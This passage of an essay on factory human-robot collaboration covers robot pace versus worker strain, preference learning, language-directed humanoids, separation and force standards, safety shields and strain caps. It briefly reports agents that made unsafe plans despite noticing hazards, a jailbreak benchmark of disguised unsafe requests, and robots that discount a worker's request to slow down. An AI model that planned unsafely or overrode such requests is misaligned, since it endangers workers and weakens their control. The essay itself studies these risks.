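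The employer has a reasonable claim to set the weight, because output pays for wages and the employer knows which orders are due. Workers can argue that they feel the strain and can judge it better than any sensor. There is some evidence that people want this control. In a study by Beschi and colleagues, which Lagomarsino and colleagues also summarise, operators preferred to decide the timing of the task themselves. Fant-Male and Pieters describe another study, in which people could adjust the robot's speed and distance. Those with experience of such robots were happy to tune the settings by hand, but novices preferred the system to choose. For new workers, then, the most important setting is the default, which someone else chooses.

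The MICoBot trials come closer to letting people decide who does what. Eighteen people each worked with the robot on one of three household tasks, such as assembling a toy car, in a mock apartment. They could refuse a step, offer to do it or suggest splitting it. Each person also worked with a robot that relied on a language model alone to divide the work. People did about 40% of the steps with MICoBot and 18% with the other robot. Yet 78% of them preferred MICoBot, probably because it completed the whole task in 78% of trials, against 28% for the other robot. People seem willing to do more if the task gets finished, so a weighting that only minimised their effort would not have matched their preferences.

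Participants agreed to 55% of MICoBot's requests at first and 86% after the robot negotiated. Yu and colleagues count this as a success, and in their trials it often was, since the robot couldn't use scissors or a drill and had to explain that. The same increase would be harder to interpret in a factory, where a worker who refuses a request, gets asked again and knows that a manager can read the log may agree without having changed their mind. None of these experiments tested factory workers choosing how to divide their own jobs, with their own pay and targets at stake.

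If slower workers lose pay or fall behind in a ranking, giving each worker a dial would still leave many choosing a pace that hurts them. It might be better for the employer and the workers' representatives to agree on a range for w. If the range were 0.9 to 1.2, each worker in the example cell could choose any pace from about 133 down to 100 housings an hour, and the employer could plan for the average. The agreement would also have to forbid managers to penalise anyone who chose 100.

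Workers can also have a say much earlier, before their welfare has to be weighed against output. *Achieving Meaningful Collaboration* (Mol, Peternel and colleagues, 2025) describes a project on fan-blade blending at the airline KLM's engine repair workshop, where skilled workers smooth out damage on jet engine blades. The researchers first watched the work, then built a simplified version in a laboratory to test different ways of sharing control between a person and a robot. Their initial findings were that the division of roles affected people's workload, acceptance of the system and well-being. Participants also used different strategies, which suggests that no single division would suit everyone.

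The researchers then took a prototype robot to the workshop and interviewed the workers who saw it demonstrated. The interviews led to changes in the hardware, layout and software, and to the idea of a mechanical device that would do the job without a robot. The team developed a device for one type of blade and a robot that workers could adjust to their own way of working. The device was cheaper for jobs that didn't need a robot, and it helped workers with no robotics expertise explain how the task should be done.

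Mol and colleagues give no figures and don't report whether the workers ended up with less strain or more control. But no choice of weight could have produced the mechanical device, because an optimiser that sets a robot's pace can't determine that the workshop would be better off without the robot.

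## Goals learned from people or given in words

Few people could say how many housings an hour they would give up to avoid a sore shoulder, but their everyday choices reveal something about that trade-off, as when a worker slows the robot arm after lunch. Engineers who let a robot learn its objective hope to estimate the trade-off from such choices. They also hope to avoid the errors people make when they write objectives by hand, which were common even among participants trained in reinforcement learning.

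### Working backwards from choices

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds behaviour that earns it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with someone's behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. The difficulty is that many rewards explain the same behaviour, and people also make mistakes. Many methods therefore assume that people usually, but not always, choose the better option. Bhat and Shi (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, use a common formula for this. With two options, a and b, it is

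P(a) = exp(κR(a)) / [exp(κR(a)) + exp(κR(b))]

R is the person's reward, and κ is how reliably they pick the better option. At κ = 0 they choose at random. After each choice, the software updates its beliefs about the person's weights with Bayes' rule:

new belief in w ∝ P(choice, if the weight is w) × old belief in w

Suppose the employer in the example cell pays partly per housing, so the worker cares about output as well as strain. The worker's reward is x − w × x²/240, the same score as before, except that w is now the weight the worker gives to strain, which the robot has to learn. The worker can set the arm to 120 or 180 housings an hour. The software considers two possible weights, initially treats them as equally likely, and uses κ = 0.1.

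| Worker's weight on strain | Reward at 120 | Reward at 180 | Chance of choosing 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 45 | 18% |
| 2/3 | 80 | 90 | 73% |

If the worker chooses 180, the probability that w is two-thirds rises from 50% to 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.18), or 80%. If the worker chooses 180 again, the probability rises to 94%.

To maximize the worker's expected reward, the robot can use the average weight, because w enters the formula only as a multiplier. This gives a pace of 144 an hour before the first choice, 164 after one choice, and 175 after two. How fast the robot learns depends on κ, which an engineer has to set or estimate. With κ at 0.01, the first choice would have raised the probability only to 53%.

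### Treating the written objective as evidence

Inverse reward design, proposed by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, applies the same reasoning to the engineer. The robot assumes the engineer wrote the reward with certain conditions in mind, and infers which true objectives would have made that reward a sensible choice in those conditions. In their example, an engineer rewards a robot for crossing dirt and grass to reach a target and never thinks about lava. When the robot meets lava, it has no good evidence of what the engineer would want, so it plans cautiously and goes around.

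Suppose an engineer in the example cell tells an arm with a top speed of 120 housings an hour to maximise output. Any weight on strain between 0 and 1 would also have led to 120 on that arm, so the engineer had no reason to include one. The employer then buys an arm that can deliver 180. A robot that takes its objective literally will run at 180. A robot using inverse reward design would take into account that the old objective is consistent with every weight from 0 to 1, so the intended pace could now be anything from 120 to 180.

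Uncertainty alone wouldn't slow the robot down, though. If all those weights are equally likely, their average is 0.5 and the best pace is still 180. To stay at 120, the robot has to guard against the less favourable possibilities, as the one that avoids lava does, or ask someone. Guarding against them could sacrifice output the engineer wanted, because the engineer may have meant output to come before everything else. The method also can't protect anything the robot can't represent, because a robot with no variable for contact between colleagues, for example, can't be uncertain about how much that contact matters.

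### A game with a shared goal

In 2016, a year before inverse reward design, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward but only the person knows what it is. The worker and the robot had partly conflicting objectives in the games described earlier, whereas here the only obstacle is that the robot lacks this information.

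Bhat and Shi summarise a finding that people may teach badly if they act as they would alone. Suppose the worker's weight is 0.85, so their ideal pace is about 141, but the arm offers only 120 and 180. The better setting is 120, but if the worker chose it every time, their weight would appear to be 1. By choosing 180 now and then, the worker would lose a little reward but show the robot that the ideal lies in between. The robot could also ask, or offer 150 to see what happens.

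A robot that is unsure of its goal also has a reason to accept correction, since a person who stops it is probably telling it something about the goal. But this reason is limited, because in simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots served imperfectly rational people better by following an estimate of what those people wanted than by obeying every order. That makes sense if someone presses the wrong button, but at a workbench it would let the software discount a worker's request to slow down because their past choices suggest they would rather have the bonus. Obedience seems the better rule for such requests, because slowing down unnecessarily reduces output by a few housings, while carrying on could injure someone.

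The larger problem for a factory is that the game has only one human, so engineers still have to decide whether that person is the worker, the employer or whoever demonstrated the task.

### Whose preferences does the robot learn?

Suppose the worker's true weight is 1, but the employer penalises anyone who falls short of 180 housings an hour, and the penalty is as bad for the worker as losing 30 housings an hour. Choosing 120 is now worth 30 and choosing 180 is worth 45, so the worker will choose 180 about 82% of the time. Software that doesn't account for the penalty will assign a 94% probability to the wrong weight after seeing the worker choose 180 twice. A worker who hurries to meet a quota will therefore appear to prefer hurrying, and the robot would raise the pace to match that apparent preference.

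Telling the software about the penalty keeps it from drawing the wrong conclusion, but it still learns very little, because almost everyone facing that penalty makes the same choice. A worker with a weight of two-thirds would choose 180 about 98% of the time, so seeing that choice raises the probability of two-thirds only from 50% to 55%. Better evidence would have to come from choices that carry no penalty, such as a speed setting that managers can't see.

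People also go along with what a robot suggests. Bhat and Shi allow for this by assuming that a person accepts a recommendation with a probability equal to their trust in the robot, and otherwise decides by the formula above. If trust is 0.7 and the robot recommends 180, a worker who accepts moves the estimate only to 55%. This correction is sensible, but it attributes the extra agreement to trust, when a worker might agree because the supervisor is standing nearby.

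Learning from demonstrations raises a form of the same problem. Senior staff and robotics experts often do the programming, and a robot that learned from them might reproduce a preference for efficiency over ergonomics that the operators don't share. Even a demonstration by an operator usually lasts minutes, so it shows how someone moves when fresh, not in the seventh hour of a shift. The operators available to demonstrate may also be the ones who could tolerate the pace, if the others have left.

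Pooling data from the whole workforce doesn't remove the difficulty. If one worker has a weight of 0.8 and another 1.2, their ideal paces are 150 and 100. The average weight gives a pace of 120, which is 20% slower than the first worker's ideal and 20% faster than the second's.

### Experiments with human partners

Bhat and Shi tested whether people benefit when a robot learns and adopts their values. Their 54 participants, all students at the University of Michigan, played a computer game in which a soldier searches a town for gunmen. At each of 40 sites, a drone reported the chance of a threat and software recommended whether to send in an armoured robot first. Sending the robot took about 15 seconds. The soldier lost 5 points of health after meeting a gunman without it. Participants decided for themselves how much health mattered compared with time.

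Each participant played three missions, one with each version of the software. The first version assumed that the participant's weights were the same as its own. The second learned the participant's weights and used them to predict the participant's behaviour, but still acted on its own weights. The third learned the participant's weights and adopted them. In the first experiment, with 30 people, the software started with an estimate of the weights based on earlier participants. In the second, with 24 people, it started with no information about the weights.

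| | Doesn't learn | Learns but keeps its own weights | Learns and adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good starting estimate** | | | |
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 36.9 | 34.5 | 39.0 |
| Performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| **No starting information** | | | |
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
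| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| Performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

With a good starting estimate, adopting each person's values made no significant difference to any of these measures. Participants were slightly less willing to rely on the software that adapted, perhaps because it was less predictable. Without a starting estimate, adopting their values clearly raised trust and reduced workload. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, 2024) reports the same pattern and describes simulations in which an adaptive robot kept people's trust across the full range of values they might hold.

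This suggests that an employer might do as well by asking similar workers beforehand as by using software that studies each worker. However, the earlier participants came from the same population as the later ones, and most of them cared more about health than time. Bhat and Shi warn that an accurate starting estimate is harder to get for a more varied group.

None of the differences in performance scores was statistically significant. The scores combined the health and time remaining according to each participant's stated priorities, so they should have shown any real benefit from adopting those priorities. Participants did trust the software more and follow its recommendations more often. In a factory, an employer could use that extra compliance to get workers to accept a faster pace. The experiments also involved no quota, manager or real injuries, so they don't test whether the method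 would work on someone who has reason to hide what they want.

### How words become motion

Some newer robots take their goals from ordinary language. Many humanoids use two AI models for this, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026). One makes a plan, and the other, a vision-language-action model, turns the plan into low-level commands. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, gives the example of asking a humanoid to "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf". Roughly, the system works like this:

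1. The reasoning model reads the instruction, looks at the scene through the cameras and breaks the task into steps, such as picking up the watering can.
2. It passes a step to the vision-language-action model as text.
3. The vision-language-action model combines the text with the latest camera images and outputs motor commands for the arms, hands and legs. As the robot moves, new images arrive and the model produces new commands.
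4. The reasoning model tracks progress, and tries again or changes the plan if a step fails.

An instruction to move a watering can specifies where the can should end up, but not how fast the robot should walk, how close it may pass to a person or how hard it may put the can down. These depend on the plan and on the examples that engineers used to train the models. Similarly, a robot told by a manager to "keep the worker supplied with housings" would be obeying whether it delivered 120 an hour or 180. So the goal is partly in the words and partly in millions of numerical settings that nobody can read as a list of priorities. By contrast, a worker's representative could at least ask to see a weight of 0.8 in a configuration file.

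The examples used for the final adaptation could matter a great deal. Parada reports that the version that runs on the robot can adapt to a new two-armed machine with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples. If the person recording them works quickly and reaches across the bench, the robot may learn to do the same.

### Language-directed robots in late 2026

Parada (2026) announced Google DeepMind's latest vision-language-action model in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* on 10 November. According to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), the company tested the model on more than 200 tasks. Success rates were 30% to 100% higher than with earlier models, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster.

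The announcement included a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2 humanoids, made by the American company Apptronik, picked loose metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. A reasoning model kept track of the work while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. The robots succeeded 96% of the time. That is much higher than the previous model's success rates in July for picking things up with the whole body, which ranged from 45.7% from the floor to 76.3% from a shelf, according to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. The gap may be partly due to the task, since sorting one kind of part is narrower than picking up objects in general.

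The trial was a proof of concept. Google DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long the task took or how fast the line ran, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). These details matter to the people on the line because, if the 96% applies to each part, a robot that delivers 120 parts an hour will get about five wrong every hour, and someone has to notice and fix them. The company said automating this work could give technicians more time for complex assembly, but that will depend partly on who has to deal with the errors.

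### When the instruction is unclear

People often give instructions indirectly, and a robot can either act on its best guess or check first. In *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Zhang, Knibbe and colleagues (2026) studied how this choice affects the effort people spend on communication. They divided 32 people into four groups of eight, which differed in whether the robot confirmed what it had understood before acting, and whether it understood correctly or made deliberate but plausible mistakes. Each person did two tasks with the robot, stocking a pretend grocery shelf and preparing a pretend injection for a critically ill patient. A second robot made scripted indirect requests so everyone saw how the first one handled them.

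Communication became hard work when the robot misunderstood people. Being misunderstood raised the odds of a higher effort rating about fiftyfold, although the study had so few people that the data are consistent with anything from a twofold to a thousandfold increase. In interviews, people said a robot was least tiring when it understood them and simply acted. If it misunderstood and simply acted, they had to spot the error, undo it and rephrase the request. Some began planning their sentences and searching for keywords the robot would recognise.

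Confirmation also seemed to add effort, but this result is shaky. Four of the seven standard errors in that analysis are all 0.002, which is implausibly small for 32 people's ratings on a five-point scale and suggests that the software had trouble fitting the model. The interviews are more informative, and they showed that people valued the confirmation and didn't mind the extra effort when a mistake could have serious consequences. Zhang and colleagues conclude that designers should adjust the effort to the stakes instead of always minimising it.

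In the example cell, a five-second confirmation of every delivery at 120 housings an hour would take ten minutes of each hour. Confirming only unusual or risky instructions would make more sense. The employer should also count the time spent talking to the robot as work. Otherwise a worker with a quota will have to fasten faster to make up the time, or will stop correcting the robot.

### Can these models recognise a bad instruction?

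On SafeAgentBench, an early test from 2024, the most cautious of eight AI agents refused only 10% of explicitly hazardous tasks, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026). Another early test found that many agents noticed a hazard but still made an unsafe plan.

Google DeepMind has since extended its ASIMOV benchmark with tests for newer risks. ASIMOV-Agentic, from July 2026, measures whether the reasoning model will refuse unsafe actions, predict whether a task is possible and ask a person for help when unsure. Parada also says that Gemini Robotics ER 2, the reasoning model from that release, is better at detecting people nearby and stopping the robot if someone comes too close.

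ASIMOV-Jailbreak, released in November, contains hundreds of unsafe requests disguised as routine ones. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) gives resistance rates of 82% for Gemini Robotics ER 2 and 99.5% for a newer model, Gemini 4 Argon. 凤凰网 says the 99.5% is a score on ASIMOV-Jailbreak, but EconoTimes says the company didn't identify it as one. The score is for Argon, not Gemini Robotics 2.5, the model that moved the arms at Mercedes-Benz. Argon helped to develop that model by generating simulated training data.

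Other tests cover what happens during a task. IS-Bench, which *EMBGuard* (2026) uses to evaluate its own safety filter, has 161 scenarios with 388 hazards and can check for danger before each action. In one scenario, a robot about to wipe a sink should first move the electric blender in it. *EmbodiSafety* (November 2026) lets a model obey, refuse, ask a question, call for human help, or accept the task with added safety conditions.

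### Harms too small to refuse

A model could do well on all of these tests and still wear a worker out, because the strain comes from the total number of handovers. At 180 housings an hour, the arm makes 1,440 handovers in an eight-hour shift. A check before each one would correctly approve it, since there is a housing to hand over, the worker's hands are free and nothing dangerous is in the way.

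Instructions can build up in the same way. Suppose a manager asks the robot to bring the housings 5% faster. The request isn't disguised or dangerous, so a model would have no obvious reason to refuse. After eight such requests, the pace has risen from 120 housings an hour to about 177. To object at the right point, the model would need a record of earlier requests, an estimate of the worker's strain and some idea of how much strain is too much. *EmbodiSafety* includes the option to accept a task with conditions, which fits this case because the robot could agree to deliver housings but no faster than 120 an hour. A useful test would run for a simulated shift and score whether the model gives that answer before the worker is exhausted.

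An instruction can be unfair without being dangerous. If a supervisor tells a robot to pass the awkward castings to the agency staff, this could be unjust even if each lift is safe. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is unlikely to make it refuse this one.

It is debatable whether a robot should judge such things. An employer has good reason not to want a machine that might refuse a lawful production order, and a worker can't rely on a judgement that might change with the next software update or a differently worded request. These objections seem right when the judgement is about pace. If a worker should have to handle at most 120 housings an hour, it is safer to enforce that limit outside the language model, where no instruction to the robot can override it.

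## Hard limits on distance, force and strain

Whether a cap of 120 housings an hour holds depends on how the scheduler or the safety controller treats it, because a "limit" in a robot's settings may only be a penalty that can be outweighed by other goals.

### Penalties, hard limits and priorities

Suppose the scheduler in the example cell maximises housings per hour, with a fixed penalty of P housings for exceeding 120. Staying at 120 scores 120, while running at the top speed of 180 scores 180 − P, so the arm runs at 180 whenever P is below 60. It would never run at 125, because the penalty there is the same as at 180. If the employer later buys an arm that can deliver 240 an hour, any P below 120 will fail to keep it to the limit, and someone has to remember to raise the penalty.

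The penalty could instead be c housings for each housing above 120. If c is above 1, the arm stays at 120, whatever its top speed. But a greater reward for each housing can still outweigh the penalty. If a late order makes each housing count double, c has to be above 2 to keep the arm at 120.

A hard limit removes every pace above 120 from the optimiser's options, so the answer is 120 however much a housing is worth.

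With a strict order of priorities (a lexicographic order), the software first finds the paces that come closest to respecting the cap, then chooses the one with the highest output. This also gives 120 housings an hour. The method differs from a hard limit when no pace is permitted, as would happen if the next station on the line needed at least 130 housings an hour and the integrator entered that minimum as a requirement too.

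| How the software treats the cap of 120 | Normally | When the next station needs 130 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat penalty P | 180 if P is below 60, 120 if it is above | 180, however large P is |
| Hard limit | 120 | No solution, so the arm does whatever the engineer specified for that case |
| Strict priority over the minimum | 120 | 120, and the next station runs short |

The penalty does worst here because it is the same P for every pace from 130 upwards, so once the arm has to break the cap, nothing limits its pace.

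When a hard limit leaves the controller with no solution, the usual fallback is to stop, which is sensible for most hazards. But an arm that stops while pressing someone's hand against a table keeps the hand trapped. A strict order of priorities works better in that case, with reducing the force first.

### How far away the robot has to stay

Speed and separation monitoring sets a hard limit on distance by requiring that the robot be able to stop before a person can reach it. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, note that the formula for this distance is now in a normative annex of ISO 10218-2, which makes it binding on anyone who claims to follow the standard. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the EU listed the standard as harmonised on 7 September 2026, so authorities there presume that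 a cell built to the standard meets the legal safety requirements it covers.

As *Safe physical HRI* (2019) sets it out, the formula is

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The worked case below uses a robot moving at 1 metre per second that takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to stop.

| Term | Meaning | Worked case |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | How far the person travels while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 m/s × 0.4 s = 0.64 m |
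| S_r | How far the robot travels before it starts to brake | 1 m/s × 0.1 s = 0.10 m |
| S_s | How far the robot travels while braking | 0.15 m |
| C, Z_d, Z_r | Allowances for how far a hand can intrude before the sensor detects it, and for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot | 0.20 m |
| S | Minimum distance | 1.09 m |

*Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) explains that a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second applies when the system doesn't measure how fast the person is moving.

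More than half of the distance comes from the person's movement, so delays add a lot to it. An extra 0.2 seconds of image processing would add 52 centimetres, because the person and the robot both keep moving during the delay. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* notes that functional safety standards require worst-case processing times in this calculation, not typical ones. The study leaves the braking distance out of its own framework because the framework aims to avoid stopping the robot. In the worked case, this would shorten the distance by 15 centimetres, which the worker would need whenever the robot did have to stop.

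Faster braking greatly reduces the distance a robot must keep from people. The robot in *Safe physical HRI* took 0.43 seconds to stop, so the person's travel alone came to 0.85 metres. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* describes a robot with a top speed of 5 metres per second that needs only 24 centimetres of separation, before allowances for intrusion and for error in the person's position. That figure seems too low, because a robot that brakes evenly from 5 metres per second over the stated 0.1 seconds travels 25 centimetres, not the stated 5. The total is probably closer to 44 centimetres.

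The formula can also give the highest permitted speed at the current distance. If the robot in the worked case brakes at a constant rate, it can move at 1 metre per second when the worker is 1.09 metres away and at half that speed when the worker is 0.69 metres away. It has to be still when the worker is within 0.36 metres. A handover usually brings a hand closer than that, so under this method the arm in the example cell would have to put the housing down and wait, or switch to a method that permits contact.

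### How hard the robot can press

In power and force limiting, the limits depend on whether the robot clamps a part of the body against something (quasi-static contact) or pushes it away (transient contact). According to IBF Solutions, force limits usually matter for broad surfaces such as the robot's arm, and pressure limits for sharp edges.

The limits are based on the onset of pain. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* explains that ISO's technical specification ruled out even slight injury and listed limits, some from a study of 100 people, for 29 places on the body. The new standard keeps these values in an informative annex, so they are guidance, but its main text refers to them and requires integrators to measure forces and pressures.

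Limits on energy are the easiest to relate to a robot's speed, since a moving mass m has a kinetic energy of ½mv². *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) lists ISO's values for blunt contact. The last column applies them to a hypothetical robot that strikes with an effective mass of 5 kilograms.

| Part of the body | Energy limit (joules) | Highest speed at 5 kg (m/s) |
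|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Hand | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Lower arm | 1.3 | 0.72 |
| Upper arm | 1.5 | 0.77 |
| Chest | 1.6 | 0.80 |

A robot that can't tell which part of the body it might hit has to assume it could hit the most vulnerable part, which here limits it to about a quarter of the speed permitted near the chest.

Researchers have criticised the basis of these limits. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* follows the specification in taking the third quartile of people's readings as the representative value. For pain onset, this means that about three-quarters of the people tested felt pain before reaching that value, yet even this value was below ISO's limits. The most that people could bear was above the limits, and very few of those who reached that point had even a minor bruise. Blunt contact at the limit may therefore well hurt but is unlikely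 to injure.

The evidence is also uneven. According to *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, most studies cover only pinching or clamping, although people can typically tolerate about twice as much force from an impact. The paper's own trial tested impacts, but only at two places on the body and with two contact surfaces.

Sharp edges are the more serious problem. Thumm and colleagues cite experiments by Kirschner and colleagues in which ISO's limits were too high to prevent skin damage when an edge clamped the body. For this case they use a much lower limit of 0.02 joules, assuming that human skin resembles the animal dew claws used in the tests. They also object to ISO's reduced-speed mode, which treats any contact below 0.25 metres per second as safe. At that speed, the invented robot has about 0.16 joules of kinetic energy, eight times their limit for a clamping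 edge.

### Pursuing output inside the limits

A planner can treat the distance rule as a cap on speed and otherwise go as fast as possible. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) derives the cap as

v ≤ √(v_h² + (aT)² + 2a(S − C)) − aT − v_h

Here v is the robot's speed towards the person, v_h the person's speed towards the robot, a the robot's braking deceleration, T its reaction time, S the current distance and C the allowance for sensing errors. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) also uses the distance to constrain speed. It assumes that the robot brakes at a constant rate and that people change their movement more slowly than the robot does. The second assumption seems reasonable for walking but less so for a sudden grab.

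Control barrier functions are a more general tool. The engineer chooses a function h that is positive when the situation is safe and zero at the boundary. The controller may then use only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive number. Let h be the distance to the worker minus half a metre, and let α be 2 per second. At 1 metre, h is 0.5, so the gap may shrink by at most 1 metre per second. At 60 centimetres, it may shrink by only 0.2 metres per second, and at half a metre it may not shrink at all. Since h can't fall any further once it reaches zero, a robot that starts on the safe side stays there. Many times a second, the controller picks the permitted command closest to the one that the output-seeking planner proposed. When the worker is far away, the two commands are the same and the limit costs nothing.

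A larger α lets the arm approach quickly and brake late, which increases output but probably feels worse to the person beside it. But unlike a weight, α doesn't move the boundary.

The guarantee holds only if a permitted command always exists. Suppose the worker is 1 metre away and walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second. The gap is allowed to shrink by at most 1 metre per second, so the arm has to back away at 0.6 metres per second, which it can't do if there is a wall behind it. An arm also can't change speed instantly, so if h depends only on distance, the arm may need to brake harder than its motors can. An engineer can fix the braking problem by defining h as the current distance minus the distance that the separation formula requires at the current speed. The robot in the screwdriving experiment described earlier used a type of barrier function.

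### A shield for learned controllers

When a robot has learned its behaviour by trial and error, nobody can read its program to see what it will do next. A safety shield checks each action before the robot carries it out and replaces those that fail. The shield that Thumm and colleagues built works like this:

1. The learned controller proposes an action, and the shield turns it into a path.
2. The shield takes the next small step along that path and adds a braking manoeuvre that would bring the robot to a complete stop.
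3. It calculates everywhere that each part of the robot and each part of the person's body could be until then, assuming that the person can move at up to 1.6 metres per second in any direction.
4. If the two could meet, it works out whether the robot could clamp the person or only push them away, and checks that the robot's energy would be below the limit for that kind of contact.
5. If the plan passes, the robot takes the step. If not, it carries out the braking manoeuvre from the last plan that passed.

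The robot therefore always has a way to stop that has already been checked. As long as the robot starts from rest, the shield always has at least one action it can permit, however badly the learned controller behaves.

This is a mathematical guarantee, but it depends on its assumptions. The shield needs the person's position, within a known error and delay, which Thumm and colleagues measured with a laboratory motion-tracking system. A hand can also briefly move faster than 1.6 metres per second, for example when someone tries to catch a falling part.

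Researchers tested the contact limits with a device that measures force and imitates the stiffness of different body parts. The robot clamped it five times for each of 20 combinations of tool shape and body part, and no reading exceeded the limit.

### How much output the limits cost

To compare the shield with other methods, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks in the robot's workspace, such as driving screws and stacking blocks, for three minutes each. They then simulated how much of its planned movement the robot would have completed under each method. The last column applies the results to the example cell, assuming the arm would deliver 180 housings an hour with no limits.

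| Method | Movement completed (blunt tool) | Provably safe under the study's assumptions | Housings an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% | Yes | 12 |
| Always stay below 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | No | 69 |
| Stop at the last moment that avoids contact | 59.2% | Yes | 107 |
| Stay below 0.25 m/s only when someone is within 0.73 m | 64.5% | No | 116 |
| Limit speed by the mass behind a possible impact | 83.4% | No | 150 |
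| Shield that treats every contact as clamping | 82.3% | Yes | 148 |
| Full shield | 92.6% | Yes | 167 |

The simplest method performs very poorly in this test because the people were almost always close to the robot. In a cell that a worker enters twice an hour, it would have little effect on the robot's work. The robot also stood still during the recordings, and people might have moved differently beside a working one. However, a trial with a moving robot gave similar figures, with 93.7% for the full shield and 55.9% for stopping at the last moment.

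The comparison suggests that safety and output do not always conflict. The full shield is the most productive of the provably safe methods because it uses more information about the situation and has to guard against fewer possibilities. Some losses of output also bring no safety benefit. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* points out that driverless vehicles and other robots also enter a robot's workspace, for example to bring parts. A system that mistakes a cart for a person will slow down unnecessarily.

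### Harm without contact

The last column of the table also shows that these limits leave out the worker's need for rest. If the employer replaces the last-moment stop with the full shield, the pace can rise from 107 housings an hour to 167, and the worker's time for each falls from 34 seconds to 22. By the strain formula used earlier, strain more than doubles. The arm is no more likely to hurt the worker, but the frequent stops under the old method also gave them rests, which nobody had listed as a safety feature.

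The formulas for distance, force and energy each apply to a single approach or contact. None includes how often these events happen, so the formulas don't account for strain that builds up over a shift. A language model that checked each handover separately would also miss this strain.

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) includes among its required references a standard on fitting workstations to people's measurements, and an integrator's risk assessment can take account of repetitive work. But the assessment happens before the cell starts production, and a manager may raise the rate a year later.

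### Capping strain

The obvious remedy is a hard limit on strain itself. A limit on posture is the easiest to build, because it depends on where the robot's arm goes. For example, the planner could treat the limit as it would a wall, and offer housings only between the worker's hips and chest and within 40 centimetres of the body. This would make each handover easier but wouldn't reduce the number of handovers.

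A cap on the number of movements, like the 1,940 per shift that Amazon's Project Elderwand arrived at, is also simple to enforce, but it does not limit their pace. Suppose the limit in the example cell is 960 housings in an eight-hour shift. The arm could deliver them at 180 an hour and finish in five hours and 20 minutes. The total strain would be 720, compared with 480 at a steady 120 an hour.

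Capping the total strain at 480 would rule this out, but it wouldn't stop the arm from running too fast after a stoppage. If the line broke down for the first four hours, the worker would have used none of the allowance, and the arm could then run at about 170 an hour for the rest of the shift. To protect the worker in both cases, the employer would need to cap the hourly pace as well as the total.

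Fatigue is harder to cap because the robot doesn't control it directly. In Dhar and Saha's warehouse model, fatigue went above the threshold of 80 despite the penalty, and making the threshold a hard limit might not have helped. Difficult picks add fatigue at random, so a worker at 79 could exceed 80 no matter what the robot does next. The simulated worker also has no option to rest. A workable cap would have to take effect well before the threshold and give the worker a break.

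A cap on strain also needs protection against unnoticed changes. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the new ISO 10218-2 requires safeguards against unauthorised changes to the settings of safety functions, including checksums, which are codes that show whether a file has changed. A rate set in ordinary production software needn't have this protection. If an employer and its workers agree on a cap, it would make sense to store it with the safety settings.

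### One cap for different workers

The main objection to a single cap is that people differ. Suppose three workers reach different levels of strain at the same pace, and a strain cost of 60 an hour is acceptable for each.

| Worker | Strain at x housings an hour | Strain at 120 | Pace at which strain is 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x²/240 | 60 | 120 |
| B | x²/160 | 90 | 98 |
| C | x²/360 | 40 | 147 |

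A cap of 120 suits worker A, leaves B with 50% too much strain and stops C from working at a faster pace that would be safe. If the employer pays by the piece, C has a legitimate grievance. Lowering the cap to 98 protects everyone but reduces output by 18%.

Individual caps would fit better, but setting them would require measuring each worker's fatigue or strength, which raises the privacy problems described earlier. The employer could also use the caps to see who can work fastest. B might reasonably prefer a badly fitting cap to having the lowest individual cap when the company next cuts jobs.

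The objection is weaker than it seems, because people also differ in how much force it takes to hurt them, and hardly anyone thinks robots should therefore have no force limits. It is better understood as an argument about where to set the cap and what to allow below it. A hard limit of 120 for everyone, with a right to choose a slower pace without penalty, would protect A and B. C would still lose some output, but that seems a smaller wrong than injuring B.

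### When stopping makes a robot fall

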